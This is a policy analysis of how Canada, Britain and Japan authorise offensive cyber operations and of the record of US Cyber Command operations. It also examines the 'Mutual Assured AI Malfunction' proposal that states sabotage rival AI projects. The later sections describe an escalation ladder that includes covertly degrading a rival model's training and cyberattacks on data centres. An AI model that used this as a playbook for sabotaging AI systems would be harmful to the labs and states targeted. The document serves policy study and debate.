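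The foreign ministry's assessments had a related weakness. The ministry concluded that operations complied with international law without explaining why. Officials told the reviewers that they looked less closely at each operation because they had already done the detailed legal analysis for its class of activity. This is a natural way to save effort under a standing approval, but it works only if the classes are narrow enough to analyse.

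The watchdog NSIRA recorded that CSE had agreed to define its activities and targets more precisely. NSIRA then examined operations themselves, including four in depth, in its *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*. It found the operations lawful but thought the applications left out information the minister needed, and recommended that CSE replace "generic" applications with individual ones.

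Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) and the foreign ministry refused. In its published response, CSE denied that the authorisations were generic, saying each was aimed at countering "well-defined threats". It said they had to be broad enough for it to act even if it had not known who or where the attacker would be when it applied. It also said it had added detail to the applications in 2021 and again in 2022.

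Both sides have a point. Nobody can write an individual application against a ransomware gang that has not formed yet, and if CSE had to wait for the gang to form, Canada would no longer have approval in advance. But this argument against requiring individual applications holds only when the target is unknown. Few companies and laboratories can develop frontier AI, and most of them are well known, so a government that wanted advance approval to disrupt one could usually name it.

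Canada may since have moved towards narrower approvals. The government's list of briefing notes for January 2026 includes Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Active Cyber Operations Authorization to Counter the Hostile Activities* (2026), with the rest of the title blacked out. An authorisation against one set of hostile activities is more specific than one against any "foreign actor", but the title alone is not enough to judge how much freedom the document gives.

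### Britain: one minister, six months, renewable

The British government created the National Cyber Force in 2020 from staff of the Ministry of Defence and two intelligence agencies, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the force's account of its methods and rules, states that the force works under three older laws on intelligence and surveillance and that its operations must fall within GCHQ's legal functions.

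The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* is the law that matters most for disruption. It allows GCHQ to "interfere with" electronic equipment as well as listen to it. It also treats any military unit that a minister requires to assist GCHQ as part of the agency. GCHQ may use these powers for three purposes: national security, particularly defence and foreign policy; the UK's economic well-being, in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad; and the prevention or detection of serious crime.

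Section 7 of Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a Secretary of State (a senior cabinet minister) authorise in advance acts abroad that would otherwise be crimes or civil wrongs under British law. An authorisation can cover one act, one operation, or all acts "of a description specified", and the last kind is a standing authority. Under the Act, acts abroad include operations that staff run from Britain against equipment overseas. The authorisation protects British staff from liability only in Britain and does not make the act lawful in the target's country.

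The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for GCHQ's functions. The minister must also be satisfied that arrangements exist to ensure that the acts and their likely consequences will be reasonable, but does not have to judge whether each act is. In practice, the minister relies on GCHQ's internal approvals for operations that he or she may never see. Unlike the Canadian Act, and unlike the section of the 1994 Act on warrants to interfere with property, section 7 does not require the minister to consider whether other means would work.

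An authorisation lasts six months, and the minister can renew it for six months at a time without limit. In an urgent case, a senior official can sign instead if the minister has expressly approved it, but that authorisation lapses at the end of the fifth working day after signature. The Act does not specify which Secretary of State has to sign. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary. The National Cyber Force says that the Foreign and Defence Secretaries are jointly accountable for its work.

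The National Cyber Force describes British oversight as among the strongest in the world, citing ministerial approval, judicial oversight and parliamentary scrutiny. Judges have a smaller role before an operation than that list suggests. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must approve GCHQ's warrants for hacking that gathers information. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, from the office that inspects the use of these powers, shows that GCHQ had moved most of its section 7 work to that system. GCHQ kept section 7 for operations that acquire no communications or equipment data. An operation that only disrupts a system fits that description, so Britain seems to have the same arrangement as Canada, with independent approval for spying and ministerial approval for disruption. However, the report predates the force, and practice may have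 changed.

Afterwards the commissioner's inspectors can read the casework and the internal approvals. In 2019 IPCO had "a high degree of confidence" that GCHQ was using section 7 properly. Two years earlier it had been less comfortable with agencies running some operations under broad authorisations. IPCO recommended a separate application for any operation likely to collect a lot of confidential lawyer-client material, and it asked GCHQ to write one for a particular case. NSIRA later asked for much the same in Canada, but for every operation.

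Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee also oversees the force, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear complaints against it. The tribunal is unlikely to hear from many foreign targets, because the force does not normally acknowledge its operations and sometimes tries to keep targets from realising that a cyber operation caused their problems.

### Japan: a commission approves, but only against attackers

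Japan started from a stricter position because its constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. In May 2025, its parliament passed two linked laws on "active cyber defence". The main law lets the government collect data about internet traffic and creates an independent oversight commission, and the second revises 18 existing laws, including those governing the police and the Self-Defense Forces (the military) (Sasakawa Peace Foundation, *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*).

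Japan's new cybersecurity law lets the police and the military enter and disable foreign servers identified as staging grounds for cyberattacks, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. To find those servers, the government may analyse technical data such as internet addresses, commands and transmission times, but not the content of messages. The police normally act first, but the prime minister can order the military to act against an especially sophisticated and organised attack from abroad. PPD-20 would have classed such operations as defensive.

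Japan is the only one of the three countries where an independent body has to approve the disruption itself. Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions* describes a panel that must give prior approval for acquiring data and for neutralising hostile servers. For servers abroad, the agencies also have to consult the foreign minister. The approval covers a particular measure against a live threat, so it has no real equivalent to Canada's one-year or Britain's six-month authorisation period.

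If there is no time to obtain the commission's approval, the law lets the police or the military act first and notify the commission afterwards. The more often officials use this exception, the less the approval requirement will constrain them. An operation against a server is most useful while an attack is under way or about to start, so officials could sincerely describe a large share of cases as urgent. The commission would then review most operations only after they had happened.

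The laws are only partly in operation. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* describes a phased start, with full effect by 2027. The legislation set a deadline of November 2026 for the powers to neutralise servers, but allows the collection of communications data to wait until 2027. If the government kept to its timetable, the police and the military now have the power to disable servers but lack part of the system for finding them. The agencies may not be ready even if the legal deadline was met, and no published record yet shows how strictly the commission reviews proposals.

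### Could any of them reach an AI project that has attacked no one?

Suppose a foreign company is training a model that its government hopes will bring a decisive military advantage. The company has not hacked anyone, and no one is using its computers for an attack.

Japan could not use its new powers against this company, because those powers apply only to servers involved in cyberattacks. If hackers took over some of the company's machines and used them to attack Japanese power stations, the police could disable those machines to stop the attack, but they would have no authority to go further and disrupt the training.

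Canada's Act could cover the company. The project is a foreign organisation's activity that relates to defence and security, and Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) counts economic interests as part of security. It would be harder to show, as the Act requires, that Canada could not reasonably achieve its objective by other means, such as diplomacy or limits on chip sales. CSE would probably also need a new ministerial authorisation (MA), since it describes its broad ones as aimed at well-defined threats, and the foreign ministry said of the first active authorisation that "other purposes would require other MAs". Two ministers would have to agree to a new authorisation, but it would not need a vote in parliament or a judge's approval.

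International law might be a stronger obstacle. The Act allows CSE to act despite the laws of Canada and of foreign states, but it does not mention international law, and NSIRA doubted that it was clear enough to let a minister authorise a breach of international law. The first authorisations required CSE to comply with Canada's international obligations. Lawyers dispute whether sabotaging the company would break those obligations, and the minister could not settle the dispute by signing an authorisation.

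Of the three countries' laws, Britain's would most easily allow an operation against a foreign AI project. Its national security and foreign policy purposes are broad enough to cover a rival's AI programme, and section 7 does not require the target to have done anything hostile. The National Cyber Force's work provides a rough precedent. The force says that it has supported the government's efforts against weapons proliferation, for example by disrupting activities connected to sanctions evasion. People who smuggle weapons parts need not have attacked anyone online either. An AI project that obtained banned chips through front companies would be quite a similar target, but targeting one that bought its chips legally would go further beyond the precedent.

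Neither CSE nor the National Cyber Force has publicly named foreign AI projects as targets, and both describe their work mainly as countering threats. But as their laws are worded, a peaceful foreign AI project's main protection against a Canadian or British cyber operation is the judgement of one or two ministers.

Very little is publicly known about how China and Russia approve cyber operations. Neither government is known to have published rules on who must approve an operation, how long the approval lasts or who reviews it. Foreign investigators sometimes trace an attack to a particular Chinese or Russian agency, but that seldom reveals whether a national leader ordered it, approved that type of operation in advance or learned of it later. The argument that democracies need standing authorities because their rivals already have them is therefore based largely on guesswork.

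| | Canada | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Defence minister, with the foreign minister's consent (active) or after consulting the foreign minister (defensive) | A Secretary of State | Police command or, for the military, the prime minister, with an independent commission's approval |
| For how long | Up to one year, then a new application | Six months, renewable without limit; about five working days if an official signs in an urgent case | For the particular measure; no general period |
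| Against which targets | Foreign people, states or organisations, where relevant to international affairs, defence or security (active); threats to designated systems (defensive) | Targets abroad, for national security, economic well-being or fighting serious crime | Servers used for cyberattacks |
| Who checks before | The foreign ministry assesses each operation; no independent approval | Internal approval stages; no judge for operations that gather no data, as of 2019 | The independent commission, except in urgent cases |
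| Who checks after | NSIRA | Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a parliamentary committee and a tribunal | The same commission |
| Could it reach an AI project that has attacked no one? | Yes on the wording, probably with a new authorisation | Yes on the wording | No |

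## What have delegated cyber authorities achieved, and how quickly?

Britain publishes its rules for cyber operations but tells the public little about the operations themselves. The United States keeps NSPM-13 secret, but American officials have described several operations to reporters, mostly on condition of anonymity, and the military has released heavily censored papers on one of them. That operation took place in 2016, two years before NSPM-13 delegated authority, so it gives some idea of the delays under the old process.

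### Glowing Symphony, the baseline from 2016

Operation Glowing Symphony was Cyber Command's attack on the Islamic State's online propaganda. The command had existed since 2009 but had carried out almost no attacks. One official said in 2019 that he could count its operations over the previous decade or so on "less than two fingers", according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020).

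Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, reconstructs the timetable from the released orders. The Pentagon ordered cyber support for the war against the Islamic State in March 2015 and set up a task force in May 2016. The plan for Glowing Symphony is dated 12 September 2016. The operation was authorised eight weeks later, on 8 November, and began that month. The final order largely copied the September plan, so most of those eight weeks seem to have been spent winning agreement rather than improving the plan.

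Much of the argument was about whether to tell other countries. The FBI and the CIA objected to attacking Islamic State networks in some 35 countries without first informing the governments there, according to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*. Planners settled on a notification plan only on 4 November. Cyber Command staff later complained that the time needed to "elevate and negotiate" objections had stopped them from doing something (the details are redacted) "as originally designed", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains*.

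The paperwork was also heavy. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment* reports that each mission needed an estimate of the intelligence it would gain or lose, a political-military assessment, a legal review and a plan, even though the command expected no collateral effects.

These papers are the best public evidence that the old process did some harm, because Cyber Command wrote them for internal use before there was an NSPM-13 to defend. Its staff had an obvious interest in facing fewer vetoes, but they also criticised themselves for not arranging enough storage for the data they took from Islamic State servers, and for having slow and untested procedures for choosing targets. Ash Carter, the defense secretary at the time, later wrote that Cyber Command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques", and that when it did produce something useful, the intelligence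 agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use.

About twenty months passed between the order for cyber support and the start of Glowing Symphony. Without the argument between departments, the operation might have started eight weeks sooner.

Cyber Command judged the operation a success because it had made the Islamic State lose time and resources. Cyber Command could easily check that its teams had carried out their tasks, but one of its briefers called measuring the effect on the enemy "a significantly more difficult task". The main outside evidence comes from Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, who tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter. That activity rose and fell in cycles until November 2016, then dropped and did not recover in the following five months. Coalition airstrikes and ground advances increased over the same period, so the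 cyber operation may have caused only part of the drop. The first phase was meant to last 30 days, but the operation was still running the following July, partly because the Islamic State kept trying to rebuild.

### The Russian troll farm, 2018

On the day of the November 2018 US midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Officials told the Washington Post, whose story the Los Angeles Times (2019) also ran, that the disruption lasted through election day and "a day or so afterward", during the vote count. They credited the operation to NSPM-13 and a new law that treated clandestine cyber operations as traditional military activity.

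Nobody has disclosed who gave the final approval, or when. The White House and the defense secretary told General Nakasone in May that defending the election was his priority. He formed a group of 75 to 80 people in July, the president signed the new memorandum in August, and in October American operatives began messaging Russian trolls and hackers to show that they knew their names. The effort took about six months from the first instruction. Because the planners knew the election date from the start, it is a poor test of how fast the system can respond to a surprise.

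The trolls reportedly complained to their system administrators. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services committee, said it was no coincidence that the election went ahead without successful Russian interference, but he could not show what the Russians would otherwise have done. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies, expected such an operation to be "more annoying than deterring in the long run". One American official conceded that it would not change the mind of "the decision-maker at the top". Radio Farda's *U.S. Cyber Force Cut Internet Access To Russian 'Troll Factory'* noted that nobody had independently confirmed the story and no Russian media had reported an outage.

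If the aim was only to keep the trolls quiet during the count, a day or so was probably enough.

### Iran, June 2019

The fastest operation on record is Cyber Command's attack on Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone on 20 June 2019, and Cyber Command struck that night, so only hours can have passed between the final decision and the effect. However, *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran* (Nakashima, 2019) reports that President Trump approved the operation himself and that it had been in the works "for weeks if not months". Its speed came from preparation and a quick decision by the president, and had little to do with delegation.

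The strike wiped a database the Guards used to choose which oil tankers to attack, and took some military communications offline, as Barnes (2019) reported in the New York Times. Officials had expected the damage to be temporary, but more than two months later Iran had not recovered the data. They also said there had been no significant covert attacks on tankers since, though Iran had openly seized a British one. Chesney (2019), in *A Cyber Command Operational Update*, expected advocates of disruption to cite the case against sceptics who argue that victims recover quickly.

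The evidence for what the US operation against Iran achieved is weaker than the detailed accounts suggest. In June, people familiar with the operation said it had disabled computers controlling rocket and missile launches. In August, a senior defence official said missile systems had never been a target. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Cyberattack Degraded Iran's Ability to Target Shipping* reports that Iran denied any attack had succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) noted that some security experts could not believe the Guards had kept no backup.

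The officials described the results to Barnes partly to answer colleagues who doubted that the strike had been worth the loss of intelligence. Once the Americans had used their access to destroy data, the Iranians could look for the way in and close it. Chesney cautioned that outsiders should not assume the Americans lost all their access, because they might have had other ways into the network.

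### TrickBot and Ukraine

TrickBot was a network of at least a million hijacked computers that Russian-speaking criminals used to spread ransomware, among other things. In autumn 2020 Cyber Command disrupted it for about three weeks, hoping to protect the presidential election, according to four unnamed officials who spoke to the Washington Post (Nakashima, 2020, *Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world's largest botnet*). Chesney (2020), in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot*, believed this was the first time Cyber Command had disrupted a non-state group outside a war. It is not public who approved the operation or how long approval took.

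The officials did not expect to destroy TrickBot. They told the Post that the operation was a way to "distract them for at least a while" (quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). Microsoft then obtained a court order and attacked the same network on 12 October, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two efforts. Eight days later, Proofpoint (2020) described their combined impact as only "moderate". The security firm Intel 471 thought that the criminals could easily rebuild with new infections, and that shutting TrickBot down would probably take successful law enforcement.

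Even less is known about Ukraine. An unnamed source told CyberScoop in November 2022 that Cyber Command had scored "a bunch of good wins" against Russian operations since the invasion, and that these justified giving it more flexibility. The source gave no dates, targets or results. Cyber Command may well have done valuable work there, but outsiders cannot judge whether delegated approval was the reason.

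### Cyber operations within larger attacks, 2025–26

Since then, the Cyber Command operations that have drawn the most attention have all been part of conventional attacks. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (The Record, 2026) cites several unnamed officials who said Cyber Command helped stop Iran from launching missiles at the aircraft by attacking a device on a connected military network. Cyber Command confirmed only that it had supported the raid.

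American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on 3 January 2026. Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (Axios, 2026) cites former officials who said the power cuts looked like the work of military hackers. According to SecurityWeek, officials told the New York Times anonymously that the United States had used cyber weapons to cut the power.

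The physical evidence suggests that an attack on substations, rather than a cyberattack, cut the power. Videos and photographs showed bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three or more substations. Grid and security experts who reviewed them for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages. The length of the outages also fits a physical attack better. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said that a pure cyberattack would be expected to cut power for only minutes, but very few areas had outages that short, and others lost power for a couple of hours.

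A cyberattack could still have come first, for example to blind the defenders briefly before the missiles arrived. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, thought the planners had probably spent months finding cyber targets, days on the physical ones, and one night on the attack itself. He considered the network an easy target even so, because it was old and poorly defended.

The clearest official acknowledgement so far came during the 2026 war with Iran. Two days after the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February, General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been among the "first movers". He said that coordinated space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors (Matishak, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). The cyber operation is documented in the sense that a named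 official described it in public. But Caine did not explain what Cyber Command had done (Breaking Defense, 2026), and he did not separate its contribution from that of the space forces.

The advantage may not have lasted long, because Iran shut down its internet about four hours into the attack (Uren, 2026, *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*). Uren suggests that a successful cyber campaign may encourage the victim to take such drastic steps, which then limit what the attacker can do. Some of the war's most effective intelligence work also relied on access that Israel had spent years building.

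| Operation | Who approved it | Time from decision to effect | Reported result and duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State media, November 2016 | An interagency process under PPD-20, with disputes going to cabinet level | Eight weeks from plan to authorisation; began the same month | Propaganda became slower and costlier; still running in July 2017 | Censored internal papers; suggestive Twitter data |
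| Russian troll farm, November 2018 | Undisclosed; officials credit the new authorities | Unknown; about six months from first instruction | Offline for a day or so | Unnamed officials |
| Revolutionary Guards, June 2019 | The president | Hours, after weeks or months of preparation | Database lost; damage lasted more than two months | Unnamed officials; denied by Iran |
| TrickBot, autumn 2020 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Moderate disruption over some weeks | Unnamed officials; security firms |
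| Support to Ukraine, from 2022 | Undisclosed | Unknown | "Good wins", unspecified | One unnamed source |
| Iranian air defences, June 2025 | Undisclosed; part of a larger military attack | Unknown | Helped to prevent missile launches during the raid | Unnamed officials; general confirmation |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Undisclosed; part of a larger military attack | Probably months of preparation | Cyber share of the power cuts unknown | Officials' hints; visible physical damage |
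| Iranian communications and sensors, from February 2026 | Undisclosed; part of a larger military attack | Unknown | Communications disrupted at the start of the war | Named general, no details |

### Did delegation make the difference?

Grant Schneider, a White House cybersecurity official, said in 2019 that the new process under NSPM-13 was "far more streamlined" and had brought "operational success", according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. In a 2022 letter, Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Angus King urged President Biden not to weaken NSPM-13. They wrote that the military had "reportedly" used the new policies "with great effect" in the 2018 and 2020 elections, according to WisPolitics' *Cyberspace solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*.

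Gallagher and King helped write the 2018 law on cyber operations, but in public they relied on press reports. Those reports came largely from unnamed officials, some from agencies that wanted to keep the new powers. Politicians who repeat such claims add little independent evidence.

Few of the known operations test the claim. Glowing Symphony came before the delegation, and the president personally approved the 2019 strike on Iran. The operations in 2025 and 2026 supported major attacks, which a president would normally have to order anyway. That leaves the troll farm, TrickBot and Ukraine. The public record does not appear to show, for any operation, both when an official below the president approved it and when it took effect, so nobody outside government can measure how much time the delegation saved.

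Around 2018, Congress also passed a law supporting these operations, and the White House became keener on them. Cyber Command had learned from its mistakes by then. Nakasone had led the task force against the Islamic State, and History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents* (2020) recounts him telling an interviewer that it was the model for the group he formed against Russia. A more experienced force would probably have achieved more after 2018 even under the old rules.

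It is still reasonable to think that delegation helped. Marks, in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS*, concluded from the declassified papers that by 2016 Cyber Command's ability to get into enemy networks had outpaced its ability to manage the bureaucracy. If approval then limited operations more than access did, loosening the approval process should have allowed more of them, and Cyber Command does seem to have gone from running almost none to running them regularly. The delegation probably saved weeks on many small operations that a president would never have found urgent.

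It is much harder to argue that delegation made operations more effective. The public hears about the operations officials want to discuss, while one that failed or hit the wrong computer would normally stay secret. Even the favourable cases are modest. Outside open war, the known targets in the years after 2018 were a troll farm, a military database and a criminal network, and the effects lasted from about a day to a few months. Erica Lonergan, an adjunct fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were ideal cases for using cyber operations to support conventional forces. She would not draw conclusions from them about a conflict with an adversary like China.

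### More requests than the force can meet

By September 2026, limited capacity was also holding operations back, not just the need for approval. Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said that demand exceeded supply while explaining that her "one single priority" was to build more capabilities for the president and the defense secretary. Otto reported that commanders were asking for far more cyber operations than the force could carry out.

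Sutton's job includes arguing for a bigger force, and she gave no figures, but her complaint fits the recent operations. Military planners now treat cyber operations as a normal part of an attack, and over about six months the Joint Staff set up a special cell to build them into operations worldwide. The shortage may also be partly a sign that the delegation worked. Commanders have less reason to ask for an operation when they expect months of argument, so easier approval may have added to the demand.

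A shortage of trained teams limits what further delegation can achieve. Suppose commanders request ten operations a month and there are enough trained teams for four. If all ten were approved on the day they arrived, still only four could go ahead, and whoever assigns the teams would decide which ones to drop, instead of the White House.

Preparing for cyber operations takes the same people as carrying them out. Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* pointed out that protecting elections by disrupting foreign networks creates a need "to establish and maintain access in advance". General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition against the Islamic State, said in 2018 that one successful cyber operation against the group had taken too long to be of use against Russia or China. A standing authority to disrupt foreign AI projects would need teams to find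 and keep access to well-defended targets for as long as the authority lasted, even if nobody ever gave the order. Those teams would have to be taken off other work.

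## Who proposes cyberattacks on rival AI projects, and what do critics say?

The best-known proposal for sabotaging rival AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting a devastating one in return.

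### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think no great power could safely let a rival get far ahead, because the rival would either dominate everyone else or lose control of its AI. Other states would have a reason to stop the rival's project whichever outcome they expected.

They would also have the means, at least for now, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are easy to find and that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building on the surface, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or infiltrate it afterwards. The paper concludes that MAIM already exists by default, so states need only recognise the position they are in and don't need a treaty to start it.

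The paper sets out the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. The first rung is espionage against a lab's staff, messages and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a model's training so that the model performs poorly. The third is overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The fourth is physical attacks on the same targets, and the last is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyber options partly to avoid them. A standing cyber authority would apply to the second and third rungs.

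The paper also proposes ways to keep such a stand-off from turning into a war by accident. Governments would explain to each other the order of steps on the escalation ladder. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help them distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. In time, AI inspectors might protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied. The authors do not want the stand-off to last for decades and hope it will give way to a slow, internationally supervised effort to build superintelligence.

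The proposal sounds more aggressive in its earlier version. The executive summary quoted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes states that "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April 2025 version, states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects". The later wording describes deterrence, which works best when nobody has to carry out the threat, and it applies only to destabilizing projects, not to all competing ones. A standing authority is permission to attack, so it fits the earlier wording better.

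RAND, an American research organisation with long-standing ties to the military, has published a model that gives some support to the idea that rivals sabotage each other by default. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. As an illustration, each country might get 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim 1. Each country gains a point by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and both end up worse off than if they had held back. In the model, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and of pre-emptive strikes makes the relationship even less stable.

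This result supports MAIM less than it appears to, because Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to restrain both sides, whereas in the basic model both sides commit sabotage. The result also depends on the payoffs. If sabotage were likely to start a war, the 4 points for sabotaging alone would be far too high, and holding back might become the better choice.

### What the paper says about readiness and who decides

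Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side's willingness to attack "must be common knowledge", so that a rival neither doubts the threat nor mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They want states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects and to gather information on the people who run those projects. In a table of policy problems, they class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical task, but class setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution.

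The account of deterrence in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not specify who would order an attack. It refers to "states" and "leaders", without distinguishing a president from a defence secretary or a commander, and does not propose that anyone approve attacks in advance. Pre-approval is therefore an inference from MAIM, based on the reasoning that a threat to stop a fast-moving project would do little to deter it if the government takes longer to decide than the project takes to finish.

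The strength of that inference depends on how much time rivals would have to respond, and Hendrycks has since weakened it. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argued that once AI systems took over AI research, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". That would also give a president enough time to approve the disruption. If the process took only days, even a government with advance approval might still fail to notice and act before it was over. Advance approval therefore makes the most difference if the process takes a few weeks.

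Some of MAIM's logic also counts against a standing authority. Each step up the escalation ladder is supposed to send the rival a signal, and political leaders would normally want to choose when to send it and how to follow it up. A secret approval would also do little to deter a rival, which wouldn't know about it. A government could announce that it had approved sabotage in advance and keep the details secret, which would make the threat more believable but give the rival a public reason to do the same.

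*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes a more modest form of preparation. It lists contingency war plans among the options for people who prefer MAIM to an American rush to build superintelligence. The plans would give leaders better choices if they suddenly decided to halt a rival's project, but that decision would still be theirs.

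Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that some of this work may need no new policy, because Cyber Command's job already includes preparing to disrupt rivals' technology, even in quiet times. They write that it "does not need much excuse" to develop attacks against AI data centres, but offer no evidence that it has done so. Their claim is plausible, since PPD-20 directed the government in 2012 to identify foreign targets and keep capabilities ready for them. But the Pentagon described a shortage of cyber teams in September 2026, so Cyber Command may not have enough people for the work.

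### Could a rival recognise the danger?

A government that planned to sabotage an AI project at the decisive moment would need to know when that moment had come. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that either superpower could tell. Arnold points out that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, while a better algorithm or training method leaves few outward signs. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost much less than American companies' models.

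Arnold describes two mistakes analysts could make about a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials would then activate their sabotage plans, Arnold writes, "unless they're already automatically activated". Or the analysts might miss a new kind of model, and the United States would fail to act against a real threat. A state could lose its independence through the second mistake, so a frightened government would tend to risk the first. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

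The difficulty is probably greater for the United States than for China. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because China's security services face few restrictions at home and its leading companies have close ties to the government. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, but this reveals less about the models still in training, which a saboteur would want to stop, than about the finished ones.

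Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and misjudge each other's progress even if MAIM had never been proposed, and that inspections would at least improve their information. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way of thinking about the race, but it is less helpful to an official who must soon decide whether a foreign training run is dangerous. Nobody has yet built the inspection system, and under a standing authority fewer senior people would review the evidence before an attack.

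Another problem is deciding what evidence would justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI progress with a nuclear launch, which is sudden and unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, so a state can always take one more without giving its rivals an obvious reason to attack. They call this "salami slicing".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their paper does draw a line, at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation with no human involvement. At that point, they write, sabotage "would clearly be warranted". They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Courts likewise apply imprecise standards such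 as "reasonable".

The argument for leaving the line vague is reasonably convincing for deterrence, but much less so for approval in advance. A president can frighten a rival without defining the line, but a commander who may act without asking again needs a description to check a target against. "Fully autonomous" research is hard to identify in a lab where AI does nine-tenths of the work and a few people still choose the experiments, because an outsider may be unable to tell whether those people matter. If the approval spells out such cases, a rival who learned its terms could stay just short of what would trigger an attack. Otherwise, the commander has to make a judgement that most people would expect from a head of government.

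### Would sabotage deter, or only delay?

MAIM is supposed to discourage states from racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, argued that even a believable threat might fail to do so. A state loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so the threat hardly changes the choice. A government that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of finishing despite its rivals' efforts would reduce that chance to zero by giving up. Unless the sabotage brings some further punishment, the government may as well try, and the only extra cost is what it spends on the attempt.

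The project might also survive a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and that cyberattacks alone may not completely prevent AI development. How long an attack could delay a project is largely a technical question, but a state that expected to recover in a month would have little reason to be deterred.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence for good. They mainly hope to delay dangerous projects for some years while states work out a safer arrangement. They argue that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it carried on despite milder attacks, it would reveal its intentions, and its rivals "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

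These next steps matter a great deal to the argument because the extra punishment that would make racing a bad choice comes from escalating to missile strikes, where the stakes are much higher. An authority limited to cyber operations would give a government only the part of the threat least likely to change a determined rival's mind. It could still delay the rival's project, which might be valuable if negotiators were ready to use the time.

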